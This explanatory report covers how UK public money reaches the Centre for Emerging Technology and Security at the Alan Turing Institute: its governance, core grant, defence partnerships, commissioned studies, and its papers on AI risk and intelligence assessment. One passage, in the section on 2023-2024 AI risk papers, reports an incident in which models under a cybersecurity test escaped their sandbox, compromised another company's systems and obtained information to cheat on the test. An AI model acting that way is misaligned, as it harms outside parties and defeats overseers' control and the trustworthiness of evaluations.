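# UK government funding of the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS)

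## What CETaS is and where it sits

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) is a British research centre that studies what new technologies, especially artificial intelligence, mean for national security. It is part of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, which launched it in June 2022. Most of its output is policy research, published as reports and shorter analyses for officials deciding how to use a technology or guard against its use by others. CETaS has no trustees and is not a separate legal entity, such as a company or charity, so an account of its public funding has to begin with the institute.

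### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute (the Turing) dates from 2015. The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, had recommended a national institute for data science, and a further government recommendation added AI to the remit in 2017. This history comes from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC)'s *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), a five-yearly assessment by a panel that EPSRC convened. MACC Hub's *The Alan Turing Institute*, a short profile, lists six founding members: the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford and Warwick, University College London, and EPSRC. The institute's offices are in the British Library in London.

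The Alan Turing Institute is both a registered charity (number 1162533) and a company limited by guarantee (number 9512457), according to its *Privacy Policy*. Such a company has no shareholders, but its members promise to pay a fixed sum if it fails. The Institute's trustees are also the company's directors.

The Turing's core grant, which covers its general running costs, comes from EPSRC. EPSRC is part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, which sits under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for research funding. The trustees have authority over the institute's work and, under charity law, control its management and administration on behalf of its beneficiaries. DSIT is not a founding member. The board can appoint its own non-executive trustees for three years, with the option of a further term, according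 to a September 2026 advertisement by the institute. Only EPSRC has a role in both funding and governance, as the core funder and a founder. Neil Viner of EPSRC was on the Turing's board when the review panel interviewed him in 2023.

The same review describes a conflict between the two routes. The joint venture agreement from the institute's founding gave each board member a veto and drew the trustees into operational decisions, which made change slow. The panel found this hard to justify, particularly as the founding universities no longer contributed core funding. Rewriting the agreement required negotiating with those universities. The panel therefore advised EPSRC to make further core funding conditional on a revised constitution by the end of 2024. In March 2024 Jean Innes, then the Turing's chief executive, wrote that the institute had significantly updated its constitutional documents.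 The founders still kept their places on the board. In December 2024 the University of Edinburgh (2024), announcing Jane Hillston as its new trustee, described a board of independent members plus one nominee from each founding member.

A funder could not run the charity, but it could set terms and wait for the trustees to meet them. Ministers relied on this in 2025 when they pressed the institute to concentrate on defence.

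The Alan Turing Institute's leadership has since changed. The Charity Commission's *Trustees* page lists nine trustees, with Doug Gurr as chair from July 2022. In July 2026 the Institute advertised for a new chair, who would need to hold security clearance or be willing to obtain it. The notice named George Williamson as the new chief executive. He came from His Majesty's Government Communications Centre (HMGCC), the government's centre for national security engineering, which announced his move in May 2026 when it named his successor. The September advertisement was for two more trustees with experience in either human resources or defence, security and national resilience.

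### Launch and origins

CETaS opened in the first months of Russia's full-scale war on Ukraine, which became its first subject. Its stated purpose was to inform UK security policy through evidence-based research across several disciplines, according to *The Alan Turing Institute launches the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security* (2022) by techUK, the technology trade body. Paul Killworth, then the government's deputy chief scientific adviser for national security, publicly endorsed it as "an innovative approach" that would help the UK remain a leading voice in international security.

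Killworth made a fuller case to the BBC's Gordon Corera, whose story is reprinted in SLPI's *New UK center will help fight information war*. Killworth argued that about a decade earlier, only government did advanced analysis of large amounts of data, "behind barbed wire". Since then, journalists, citizens' groups and academics had acquired much of the same capability. Centres such as CETaS would add more specialist teams able to investigate claims, and officials told Corera that they wanted expertise to grow outside government. This gives the state a reason to fund research it does not carry out itself. Corera called the new centre "government-funded" but did not give an amount or name a department.

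The first publication, *The Information Battlefield: Disinformation, declassification and deepfakes*, argued that open data had helped people trying to establish the truth about the invasion. Commercial satellite imagery had shown the Russian build-up beforehand. Tech Monitor, a trade news site, highlighted another example from the paper, a NASA system for detecting fires from space. Its near real-time heat spots marked likely Russian attacks while Moscow was denying the war and blaming Ukrainian terrorist groups. Western governments had also helped by declassifying intelligence about Russia's plans. The authors limited the claim to Western audiences and warned that Russia was having more success in China, India, Africa and the Middle East.

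Two anonymous government officials wrote the first publication from CETaS, which existed to build expertise outside government. This is good evidence that the centre was close to government at the start, but much weaker evidence about the independence of later work, which the centre's own researchers and outside academics wrote.

A second paper, *The Future of Open Source Intelligence for UK National Security*, dated 7 June 2022, came out with the launch and was more critical of the government. CETaS produced it jointly with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. In it, Janjeva, Harris and Byrne examined how the intelligence community used publicly available information, such as satellite pictures and social media posts. They found the government's efforts fragmented and wanted open-source work to become a core intelligence discipline. One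 unnamed official told them that open sources supplied 35% of intelligence but received only 1% of the funding relative to classified sources, though a single official's estimate is weak evidence for those figures. They also reported that regulatory and technical limits sometimes kept government analysts from seeing open material, and that decision-makers paid more attention to documents stamped "SECRET".

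RUSI was a partner for the launch of CETaS, and the centre's people and working method also go back to it. Alexander Babuta was a research fellow at RUSI in April 2020, and Ardi Janjeva, the first author of the open-source paper, is a former research fellow there. With Marion Oswald, they wrote *Artificial intelligence and UK national security* (2020), a study of AI in intelligence work that GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, had commissioned from RUSI. They wrote that its purpose was to establish an independent evidence base for future policy on national security uses of AI. They consulted people from the security agencies, the police, private companies, universities and civil society, and reviewed the existing literature. One chapter covered regulation, guidance and oversight. They thanked the project's steering committee for comments on an earlier version.

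In public comments on the study, Babuta argued for adopting AI with conditions. Babuta said hostile actors would use AI against the UK, so the national security community needed to be able to "innovate and adapt in a controlled way". The Financial Times carried the comments, and RUSI's *UK intelligence urged to step up AI use to counter cyber threats* (2020) reproduces them. Much of what CETaS later published addresses the balance between using AI and controlling it.

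The arrangement moved to the Turing largely unchanged. An agency asks a question, researchers outside government interview people inside and outside it, and a public report follows. By the time Government Transformation published *AI pivotal for national security decisions*, Babuta was director of CETaS and speaking for a Turing study that GCHQ had again commissioned, this time with the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for ministers and senior officials.

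### Staff, network and publications

CETaS is part of the Alan Turing Institute's defence and security programme, which the institute now calls the Defence and National Security grand challenge. The *Anna Knack* entry in the institute's research repository places the centre under "Defence and national security", which is itself under "Core Research". The "Core Research" label describes the centre's place in the organisation chart and does not establish that the core grant pays for it.

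The mission has changed its wording since 2022. Policy Commons' *Centre for Emerging Technology and Security*, a catalogue entry, preserves the early version, in which the aim was to inform security policy through evidence-based, interdisciplinary research. By spring 2026 the aim was to "strengthen UK security through pioneering research and insights", in the words of a recruitment notice that survives as Resuminder's *Research Associate, Centre for Emerging Technology and Security*. The new sentence makes security itself the goal and leaves policy to the list of tasks underneath. There are three of these:

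- advising the national security community on effective and responsible use of AI
- assessing threats and opportunities abroad, such as geopolitical competition or AI-enabled disinformation
- shaping policy, for instance by studying public attitudes or advising on changes to the law

CETaS's tasks and team still look like those of a policy research unit, so it would be easy to read too much into the mission statement. In an August 2026 job advertisement, the Alan Turing Institute described the team as a mix of researchers, technologists, former policymakers and practitioners, with backgrounds ranging from data science to criminology and law.

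That advertisement also shows how the centre works day to day. It offered a research associate £45,000 to £50,000 on a one-year contract, with a possible extension. The associate would run interviews and other mixed-methods research, write for readers without technical training, help to organise workshops, and advise policymakers and regulators. The associate would also help to find new research collaborations or funding opportunities, so even fairly junior staff have some part in raising money. Besides providing funding, the government has a say in who can work at the centre. Applicants had to be eligible for Security Check clearance, a standard level of government vetting, and the government's defence and security partners might screen the successful candidate before any offer. Many other posts in the defence programme require higher clearance, and the partners' restrictions can rule people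 out because of nationality, place of birth or foreign connections.

Babuta's directorship is the clearest part of the leadership. The 2026 recruitment notices do not name a director, and the August post reported to a senior research associate. The Alan Turing Institute's speaker list for its 2025 AI UK conference gives Janjeva that title, and Janjeva was still publishing for the centre in January 2026. Anna Knack was the centre's lead researcher in February 2026, according to DGI's conference speaker page *Anna Knack*, and also led the Turing's work on defence AI policy.

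CETaS also has visiting fellows, including Muffy Calder, who chairs the Technology Advisory Panel at the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), the body that oversees the intelligence agencies' use of surveillance powers. Calder declared the fellowship in IPCO's *TAP Members Register of Interest July 2025* (2025), along with research funding from EPSRC. The declaration matters because GCHQ, one of the agencies IPCO oversees, has commissioned work from CETaS.

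Beyond its staff, CETaS has a wider membership, the CETaS Network, which students, researchers and practitioners can join for free. Members receive research news and invitations to workshops and events (University of Aberdeen, *Join the CETaS network*). CETaS staff also meet government and industry partners every quarter to discuss technological trends. Stockwell, Lloyd and Janjeva (2026) drew on these meetings in *CETaS Outlook* to list developments to watch in the coming year.

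*CETaS Outlook* belongs to the Expert Analysis series, the shorter of the centre's two main formats. The other is the Research Report, which is based on new evidence. Safe and Trusted AI's *Anna Gausen co-authors research paper* (2024) describes a report on generative AI for which the authors interviewed more than 50 experts in government, universities and elsewhere. One of the authors, Anna Gausen, came from outside the centre. Some projects are joint from the start. In late 2025 CETaS and CSEP, a centre at Imperial College London that works on UK competitiveness, were studying the market for AI assurance in defence and security, meaning services that check whether an AI system is fit for use. In an interview about the project, CSEP (2025) linked it to DSIT's priority of growing that market.

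EPSRC's reviewers named CETaS among the parts of the Turing that added something universities could not easily supply, because it brought policymakers together with researchers from many disciplines. Their judgement deserves some weight, since the panel was also blunt about the institute's governance and finances. But two of its eight members worked for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm and a partner in the Turing's security work. The published review also does not set out how the panel measured the centre's impact.

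### Neighbouring centres and institutes

CETaS mainly studies policy, while two similarly named centres at the Turing, the Defence Artificial Intelligence Research Centre and the AI for Cyber Defence Research Centre, do technical research on AI for military use and for protecting networks. National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute announces new programme to defend UK against cyber-attacks* lists all three as part of the institute's existing work in the field.

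That division has become less clear. In April 2026 the Alan Turing Institute set up another centre within its defence programme, AI for Data-Driven Advantage (AIDA). That July it advertised for a deputy lead for AIDA to produce policy research on defence AI for the Ministry of Defence and its allies, with public reports, workshops and advice to officials. The job closely resembles a senior post at CETaS, apart from its narrower military audience.

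The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of DSIT and tests advanced AI models for the government, which CETaS does not do. The two are indirectly connected through the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a public-private partnership that the government announced in November 2024. Government Technology's *New Laboratory for AI Security Research* lists the Turing and the AI Safety Institute as separate partners. LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* identifies the partner at the Turing as the whole defence programme, so money for LASR does not necessarily go to CETaS.

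## How public money reaches CETaS

Public money can reach CETaS through the Alan Turing Institute's core grant, the institute's partnership with the defence and intelligence agencies, commissions for single studies, and joint projects with universities. The partnership is probably the most important, because the agencies pay for the programme that CETaS belongs to. The institute's *Annual Report 2024-25*, which contains the accounts to March 2025, shows what government pays the institute as a whole but gives no budget for CETaS. Other documents name some of the agencies that support the centre's work, but it is unknown how much of the agencies' money goes to the centre.

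### The core grant

EPSRC pays the core grant and sets its conditions, while the Turing's trustees approve the annual budget. The current grant is £100 million over five years, as UKRI stated in *£100 million investment in The Alan Turing Institute announced*. Some news outlets have wrongly reported it as £100 million a year. The institute's accounts show that EPSRC awarded £18 million for 2024-25, rising by £1 million a year to £22 million in 2028-29.

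That was still an increase on 2023-24, when EPSRC paid £10 million towards core costs and a separate £5 million for work on AI and the environment, according to The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023-24*. The new grant was also the institute's first multi-year settlement since 2015.

Most of the core grant pays for things the whole institute shares. EPSRC listed the executive team, finance, legal and HR staff, IT and rent, along with some costs closer to research, such as events and programme management. The grant also "underpins some of the research programmes", but EPSRC did not name them. CETaS works from the institute's offices, so it benefits at least indirectly. It is unclear whether the grant pays any CETaS researchers.

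The trustees can also move general funds into research. In 2024-25 they set aside £5 million to develop the institute's new programmes in defence, environment and health, and the institute spent £1.95 million of it that year. The core grant supplied £17.8 million of the £20.9 million that came into the general fund, so some of the £5 million very likely came from the core grant. The accounts do not break down the spending by field or by centre.

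### From grants to contracts

Government also pays the Turing through contracts and other grants. Broadly, a grant supports an agreed purpose, while a contract buys a service. The table's figures come from the Charity Commission's *Financial history* page for the institute, except the contract share, which is calculated from them.

| Year to 31 March | Total income | Government grants | Government contracts | Contracts as share of income | Total spending |
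|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £37.27m | £18.95m | £2.86m | 8% | £31.69m |
| 2022 | £51.07m | £34.97m | £2.67m | 5% | £39.31m |
| 2023 | £52.45m | £32.13m | £5.63m | 11% | £47.27m |
| 2024 | £45.04m | £21.87m | £9.02m | 20% | £52.99m |
| 2025 | £48.97m | £24.16m | £12.94m | 26% | £58.13m |

Between 2021-22 and 2024-25, the institute's contract income nearly quintupled and its government grants fell by almost a third. The total barely changed, from £37.6 million to £37.1 million, but government was using far more of it to buy specific work.

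Grants fell largely because temporary programmes ended. One UKRI programme, AI for Science and Government, brought in £9.1 million in 2022-23 and £0.2 million the following year. The core grant rose over the same period.

The contract figures cover every part of government, so they do not measure defence spending alone. In spring 2025, for example, the government commissioned Turing researchers to find out, using health queries, how small a language model could be and still reason well about a complex task.

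The Alan Turing Institute spent £9.16 million more than it received in 2024-25, after a deficit of £8.78 million the year before. It covered the difference from reserves, including money that EPSRC and other funders had paid in earlier years. The institute attributed the deficit to starting new projects while it was still reviewing the old ones. It also revised its 2023-24 income down to £44.2 million because it had overclaimed £837,579 from EPSRC on one grant. The Charity Commission's table still shows the original figure.

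Accounts for 2025-26 may not appear until the end of 2026 or later. The trustees signed the previous year's on 9 December 2025.

### The defence and intelligence partners

The Ministry of Defence and GCHQ have been public partners in the Turing's defence programme since it began. MI5, the domestic security service, had worked with the institute since 2017, but the two disclosed this only in 2022, according to The Stack's *MI5 revealed as silent partner to Alan Turing Institute since 2017*. The institute now counts them and Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, as a single strategic partner, "UK Defence and Security".

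The partners provide money as well as advice. An annex to EPSRC's review lists the work that the Turing considered its most significant. One entry describes the partners as continuing to "rely on (and invest in)" the institute, and includes CETaS among the partnership's achievements. This links the centre to the agencies more closely than its place on an organisation chart does, but the entry gives no sums.

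Public money reaches CETaS through Turing Innovations Limited, a company wholly owned by the Alan Turing Institute. In its 2023-24 accounts, the institute described the company as the holder of the "defence and security commercial partnership". The company's income was £10.3 million that year and £14.4 million in 2024-25.

That increase, about £4.1 million, is close to the £3.9 million rise in the institute's government contracts over the same year, so defence and security work probably accounts for most of the recent growth in contracts. But in 2024-25 the company took in £1.4 million more than the institute's total from government contracts, and the accounts do not explain the difference. They also do not show how much GCHQ, MI5, the Ministry of Defence and Dstl each paid.

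In 2024-25 the charity charged the company £8.5 million for staff and other costs, about 60% of the company's spending. The company also gave £980,109, equal to its surplus from the year before, to the charity's unrestricted funds. Money from the security agencies therefore pays for Turing employees, and a small part of it can support unrelated work.

CETaS staff are presumably among those employees, since the centre is part of the defence programme, but the accounts do not break down the charge. The Alan Turing Institute named Dstl as the funder of the neighbouring Defence Artificial Intelligence Research Centre. In the following year's report, the institute listed the two centres together without naming a funder for either.

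Outside partners can formally influence the research portfolio through a Strategic Partners Board, which advises the trustees and the executive team on it. For work under contract, the agencies also decide what to buy, as any customer does.

Some of the Turing's money for defence research comes from abroad. DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's national defence research organisation, paid the Turing just over £1 million in 2024-25 for work with experts from the defence programme. The nine DSO projects in 2023-24 included research on disinformation, which CETaS also covers, but the Turing's description of them does not mention the centre. Even a complete figure for the defence programme would therefore overstate what the UK government paid.

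### Commissioned studies

Commissions give the clearest link between individual agencies and specific CETaS work. For example, the Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO) and GCHQ commissioned the centre's 2024 study of AI in national security decisions. The UK government's April 2024 news story *AI will be key to future national security decision making* names them as joint commissioners and CETaS as the independent author.

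As part of the study, CETaS and partners from the security policy community ran a tabletop exercise, a simulated scenario that participants talk through, to see how senior decision-makers would respond to intelligence reports based on AI. The Alan Turing Institute described the study as the first of its kind. The government probably also contributed officials' time, which would not appear in the institute's income.

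Neither the government's announcement nor the Turing's summary of the project gives a price. JIO and GCHQ could have bought the study under a contract with Turing Innovations Limited, in which case the fee would be part of that company's income. They could also have given the charity a grant for this project alone. Or GCHQ, which was already paying into the defence programme, might have counted the study as part of that arrangement and paid nothing extra. The Turing does not name JIO as a partner, so JIO's share may have needed a separate agreement.

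A contract notice, a parliamentary answer or a reply to a freedom of information request could show what the sponsor paid for the research. The word "commissioned" identifies only who asked for it. The same applies to other CETaS reports with a government sponsor.

### Joint projects with universities

The funder can be harder to identify when CETaS works with a university. CSEP, the Imperial College centre that studied the market for AI assurance with CETaS, explained how the project served the centre's aims and the government's priorities, but did not name a funder or give a sum. Each centre may have paid its own staff from existing funds, in which case the project would have had no separate budget.

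Research councils also fund joint work on national security directly. EPSRC awarded £1 million to the Turing, the University of Warwick and several other universities for AiTASHA, a project to build AI tools that work alongside intelligence analysts. Government defence and security partners are closely involved, according to the University of Warwick's *New research consortium will use AI to support national security analysts*. The award shows that EPSRC can fund security research at the Turing outside the core grant, but it is not good evidence that CETaS received money, because the project is technical and CETaS mainly studies policy.

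In 2024-25 the Turing awarded £14.6 million in grants to partner institutions, a quarter of its total spending. Most of the large recipients were universities, but £477,337 went to the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, so money moves in both directions between the institute and the security agencies. The accounts do not give the purpose of that grant.

### Why the centre's budget is hard to trace

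The Turing's accounts sort money by who provided it and what restrictions came with it. The notes list eleven named restricted funds, which hold money given for a particular purpose. They include funds for air traffic control, personalised healthcare and digital identity, but none for CETaS. A twelfth, the "other research fund", combines smaller grants from charities, businesses and government departments. It received £5.3 million in 2024-25, which could include a grant for a CETaS study.

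The accounts also give no headcount for CETaS. They list the institute's employees only by broad function, with 144 in "Science and Innovation" and another 175 supporting them. Staff costs across the institute averaged about £73,000 per employee in 2024-25, so a headcount for CETaS would allow a rough estimate of its staff costs, which are probably its largest expense.

The way the Turing records grant costs makes the figures even harder to use. It records the full expected cost of a grant to another institution in the year it makes the award, although the work may last up to three years. A joint project could therefore appear as a large cost in one year and nothing in the next, even if the researchers worked steadily throughout. EPSRC's 2024 review also found that the institute's financial oversight was too weak to show how it spent all its public funding.

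Job advertisements are weak evidence of how CETaS is funded. In August 2026 the centre advertised a one-year research post, as a centre that depends on short commissions might. But the Alan Turing Institute was also advertising fixed-term posts in communications and fundamental research that month, so the contract may reflect the institute's general practice.

Some payers may also prefer not to be named. MI5 was a partner for about five years before this became public, and an agency that keeps its involvement quiet is unlikely to publish what it spends. Secrecy would not explain every gap, since the government openly named JIO and GCHQ as sponsors of the 2024 study without giving its price.

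### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

The Laboratory for AI Security Research is the programme most likely to cause confusion, because the Turing is a partner and the programme's initial public funding, £8.22 million, has been published. In *Laboratory for AI Security Research to drive innovation in UK national security*, Horton (2024) named the Turing, the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the innovation company Plexal as organisations that would deliver the work.

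The £8.22 million was therefore for the whole laboratory. The Turing's 2024-25 accounts do not give the institute's share or include a separate fund for it. Any payment to the Turing could have gone to the technical centres in the defence programme, whose work on protecting AI systems matches the laboratory's purpose more closely. CETaS may have received some of the money, but neither the accounts nor Horton's article shows that it did.

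## What the funding produced: the reports on AI and security

CETaS publishes its reports, so outsiders can judge the work without knowing what it cost. The centre has studied how government should guard against AI and how government should use it. The 2024 study that JIO and GCHQ commissioned is about government's use of AI.

### Papers on AI risk, 2023 and 2024

In August 2023, CETaS and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), an independent think tank, published *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a guide for UK policymakers. It sorts risks by when they arise in the life of an AI system. A law firm's summary, CMS Law-Now's *A roadmap to a resilient AI ecosystem* (2023), lists three stages: design, training and testing; immediate deployment; and longer-term deployment. The distinction matters for policy because testing before release cannot catch a harm that appears only once many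 organisations depend on a system.

CLTR's *Paper launch* described the UK as "inadequately resilient" to AI risk, and the two centres wanted the government to act decisively. That autumn, the government hosted an international AI Safety Summit and set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* calls the first state-backed body focused on advanced AI safety in the public interest. The timing is weak evidence that the centres influenced these decisions, since CLTR itself said the government had already "shown increasing ambition" to lead on AI risk.

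There is better evidence that CETaS had access. The UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the summit, thanks eight expert reviewers, including the centre's director, Babuta, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. But the reviewers only offered comments for consideration, and the paper was not a statement of government policy.

*The Rapid Rise of Generative AI* (Janjeva, Harris and colleagues, December 2023) widened the subject from malicious use to include carelessness. UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights unintended risks to national security in generative AI* reported that the main point from consultations with more than 50 experts was that people could unintentionally damage national security and public services by using the tools badly, trusting the output too much, or taking excessive risks for fear of missing out.

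The government had by then published its own assessment, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, in which it expected digital harms such as fraud, impersonation and cyber-attacks to be the most likely and most serious up to 2025. The CETaS report therefore came too late to have prompted the government's interest in the subject.

*Evaluating Malicious Generative AI Capabilities*, a July 2024 briefing paper by Janjeva, Mercer and colleagues, returned to deliberate misuse, covering malicious code, radicalisation, and weapon instruction and attack planning. It combined published research with the views of government practitioners to forecast "inflection points", where generative AI could significantly increase the risk to society. Earlier studies had concentrated on changes in the technology, but this one also considered how ready malicious actors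 were to use it. A model might be capable of helping with a harmful task for some time before many people tried to use it that way, so officials who watched only model test results could misjudge when the danger would rise.

The technical parts of these papers are out of date, especially on cyber-attacks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. No malicious person directed them, so the incident also falls outside a framework built around malicious users. It provides little evidence about how quickly criminals adopt new tools, and the 2024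 paper's discussion of that subject is less dated.

CREST's *The growing importance of AI evaluation in addressing security risks* lists both the August 2023 and July 2024 papers as further reading. This shows that specialists knew of the papers, but not that the papers changed any policy.

### AI in strategic decision-making

JIO and GCHQ asked CETaS how analysts should tell senior decision-makers about intelligence that AI had helped to produce. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) call this "AI-enriched intelligence", meaning insights partly or wholly from machine-learning analysis or from generative systems such as large language models. They focused on senior civil servants and the ministers who attend the National Security Council.

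The Iraq war was the background to the question. The Butler Review of 2004 found that several key intelligence judgements before the invasion had not properly reflected the limits of the evidence. In response, the government created the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for analysts across government. AI could cause a similar problem if a minister received a confident statement without learning how unreliable the system behind it was.

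The research ran from June 2023 to January 2024. The team reviewed the literature and spoke to 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials in interviews and focus groups. A few experts from universities and industry also contributed. Then 16 senior officials took part in the tabletop exercise on election security. The researchers gave them outputs from a fictional but technically plausible system for classifying information.

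The officials examined the AI-enriched intelligence much more closely than they normally examined other sources. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. All of them were uncomfortable with systems whose reasoning nobody could interpret, and they wanted corroboration from other intelligence. They thought an AI finding could justify further investigation but not, on its own, high-stakes action.

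Another problem in the exercise was that participants with technical knowledge led the conversation, and others dropped out of parts of it. One participant admitted to knowing "so little about AI" that making a decision felt impossible. The exercise covered one scenario with 16 people, and the authors warned that participants may have behaved differently because researchers were watching. The participants were officials, so the results are only indirect evidence of how ministers would react.

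Hughes and colleagues firmly supported using AI because analysts cannot read everything that is now available, and AI can search more of it. They cited a Deloitte estimate that such tools could save an analyst more than 45 days a year. They also warned that models can reproduce bias in their training data, and that in one study model performance declined over time in 91% of cases. An early AI warning of an imminent attack might also stay in a decision-maker's mind even after human analysts had judged the risk to be lower.

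The strongest claim in favour of AI in the body of the report is that refusing to use it breaches the professional standard of comprehensive coverage if AI demonstrably provides insights that other methods cannot. The executive summary omits this condition and says that choosing not to use AI "risks contravening" the standard. Anyone who read only the summary would have seen a stronger case for adoption.

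### Conveying uncertainty to ministers

The authors proposed simplifying the technical information at each step between the AI system and the minister. An analyst would start with detailed information, such as the origin of the training data, error rates, precision (the share of a model's alerts that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases it finds). The analyst would reduce this to two measures, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and then combine those into a single rating of "statistical confidence".

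That rating would feed into the two scales that analysts already use, which the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes. The Probability Yardstick matches words to ranges of likelihood, so "highly likely" means roughly 80% to 90% and "realistic possibility" means from about 40% to just under 50%. A separate confidence rating of high, moderate or low shows how solid the basis for the judgement is. Analysts can therefore judge an event highly likely but have low confidence in that judgement, for instance because the situation is changing quickly.

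A single rating is easy to use, but it doesn't show why confidence is low. A model that is usually right but erratic could receive the same rating as one that is consistently mediocre, although a decision-maker might treat them differently. The authors proposed keeping the main assessment readable for everyone and offering the technical detail on request, perhaps in an annex.

Their six recommendations were:

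- PHIA guidance on describing AI-related uncertainty, with standard terms and a threshold for telling decision-makers that AI was involved
- a layered presentation, with technical detail available to those who want it
- a review of what training analysts need
- basic training on AI for decision-makers and their staff
- short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes decisions that rely on AI
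- a formal accreditation programme for AI systems in intelligence analysis, with each organisation checking whether a system suits a particular task

The scheme suits systems that produce an output for a person to assess. It is less suited to models that take many steps on their own, like those in the OpenAI incident, because accuracy on one task is weak evidence of what such a model might do during those steps.

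### What government did next

When the report came out in April 2024, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, promised to "carefully consider" its findings. In its announcement, the UK government accepted none of the six recommendations by name. It cited action already under way, including a framework for using generative AI in government, which cannot have resulted from the study. Dowden left office less than three months later, when the Conservatives lost the general election.

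In March 2025 the government published guidance in the area of the first recommendation, including the explanation of the two uncertainty scales and the *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025). Neither document mentions AI. Under the standards, analysts should record "any methods or techniques" they use, which could cover AI, but there are no standard terms for its limitations and no threshold for disclosure. PHIA may have issued more specific guidance internally, but the public texts show no sign that it adopted the recommendation.

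In a later CETaS report, *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) reported that no authoritative, independent body existed to inspect and approve AI systems for defence and security. CETaS had called for a formal accreditation programme in intelligence analysis almost two years earlier.

Practice inside the agencies was further ahead. GCHQ had built Bailo, a tool that stores records of AI models and puts each one through technical and policy reviews. These reviews resemble the checks that the 2024 report recommended for individual organisations. But one official told the researchers that assurance in national security had developed rapidly over the previous five years, so the improvement began well before the report.

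### Assurance, research security and sovereignty

The January 2026 paper on AI assurance came out of the joint project with Imperial College London's CSEP, which supported the research. The team reviewed government guidance and held 15 interviews with officials and companies between August and October 2025.

The researchers found large differences within the sector. The intelligence agencies had started early and did most of their checking themselves. Defence had "pockets of excellence", but interviewees described its AI assurance as "nascent" and "not mature". One said colleagues saw assurance as standing still when they could be delivering. Police forces took different approaches, and some worried about depending on a few companies that already had security clearance.

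Outside checkers could not see the secret data or uses they needed to test against, and short contracts gave them little reason to invest. Buyers had no certification scheme to help them identify good checkers. The authors suggested publishing more of the sector's requirements, certifying providers, forming partnerships that last several years, and trying outside checkers first on low-risk systems. One interviewee favoured having government set the standard, contractors test against it and government validate the result.

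DSIT had already announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods in September 2025 and was working on a certification scheme for assurance professionals, so neither is evidence that the paper changed policy. The trade association techUK did cite CETaS research in *The UK’s defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, which argues that a country unable to test its own military AI has to rely on the seller's word.

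In 2025 CETaS also reported on protecting UK AI research from espionage. The subject was relevant to its host, the Alan Turing Institute, which works with the UK's security agencies and a foreign defence laboratory.

In 2026 the centre's research turned to national strategy. An April report urged the UK to prepare for several possible directions in AI. *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Horton, 2026) summarised the report's argument that future breakthroughs were unlikely to come from larger models alone and would also involve hybrid systems and specialised models. On 18 November the centre published a roadmap for AI sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the AI it relies on.

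By then the subject was already prominent. *Locked in*, by the London think tank IPPR, says that the United States had restricted access to the most advanced AI and asked companies to hold back new models from the UK's AI Security Institute. Stan (2026) reported in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* that George Williamson, the Turing's chief executive, had argued in October that the UK needed its own AI because others could cut off foreign systems. The same month, Daws (2026) reported in *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan* that the prime minister's science advisers had warned that Britain could become merely a high-value customer for AI.

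The government also had its own £1.1 billion plan, which SC Media UK covered in *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*. The CETaS roadmap may affect how ministers spend the money, but it did not put AI sovereignty on their agenda. So many advisers are pressing the same subject that a later decision would be hard to trace to the roadmap.

### Independence from sponsors

The government called both CETaS and its 2024 study "independent", and Babuta used the same word for the centre's research. The study carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and do not necessarily represent those of the Turing or any other organisation. The disclaimer makes clear who is responsible for the conclusions, but not how much the sponsors shaped the work that led to them.

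JIO and GCHQ chose the topic, and the question presupposed that AI-enriched intelligence would reach decision-makers. Several harder subjects were out of scope, including the use of AI to justify investigations or warrant applications and how vulnerable the agencies' systems were to attack. The authors recommended these for future research but did not explain who had set the scope. Because the report was unclassified, they could not discuss how much the assessment community already used AI.

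The agencies' cooperation was essential too. The interviews the report cites are with government participants, and the authors thanked two people, by first name only, for "facilitating stakeholder engagement". Outsiders could hardly have found these interviewees without help, but officials who arrange access can influence whom researchers meet. As the report disclosed, one of its four authors, Amy Harland, was a serving diplomat working on digital transformation at the Foreign Office, and another, Richard Carter, ran a company specialising in human-machine teaming. That field stood to gain from wider use of AI.

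Some of the findings were awkward for government. Hughes and colleagues wrote that the government had no formally agreed minimum technical standards for its AI systems. They found that knowledge of AI varied greatly among senior decision-makers, and concluded that relying solely on systems nobody could interpret would pose "significant challenges" to rigour and transparency. Their accreditation programme would cost money and add a check on the agencies' own tools.

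The report is a fairly mild test of CETaS's independence. Its criticism about standards applied to government as a whole, and the same passage credited the intelligence agencies with detailed policies. None of its six recommendations was for an agency to stop doing something. Training and accreditation would also make AI easier to adopt, which GCHQ wanted. In a foreword, GCHQ's director and the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee called the report "welcome" and warned that without AI "we risk drowning in data".

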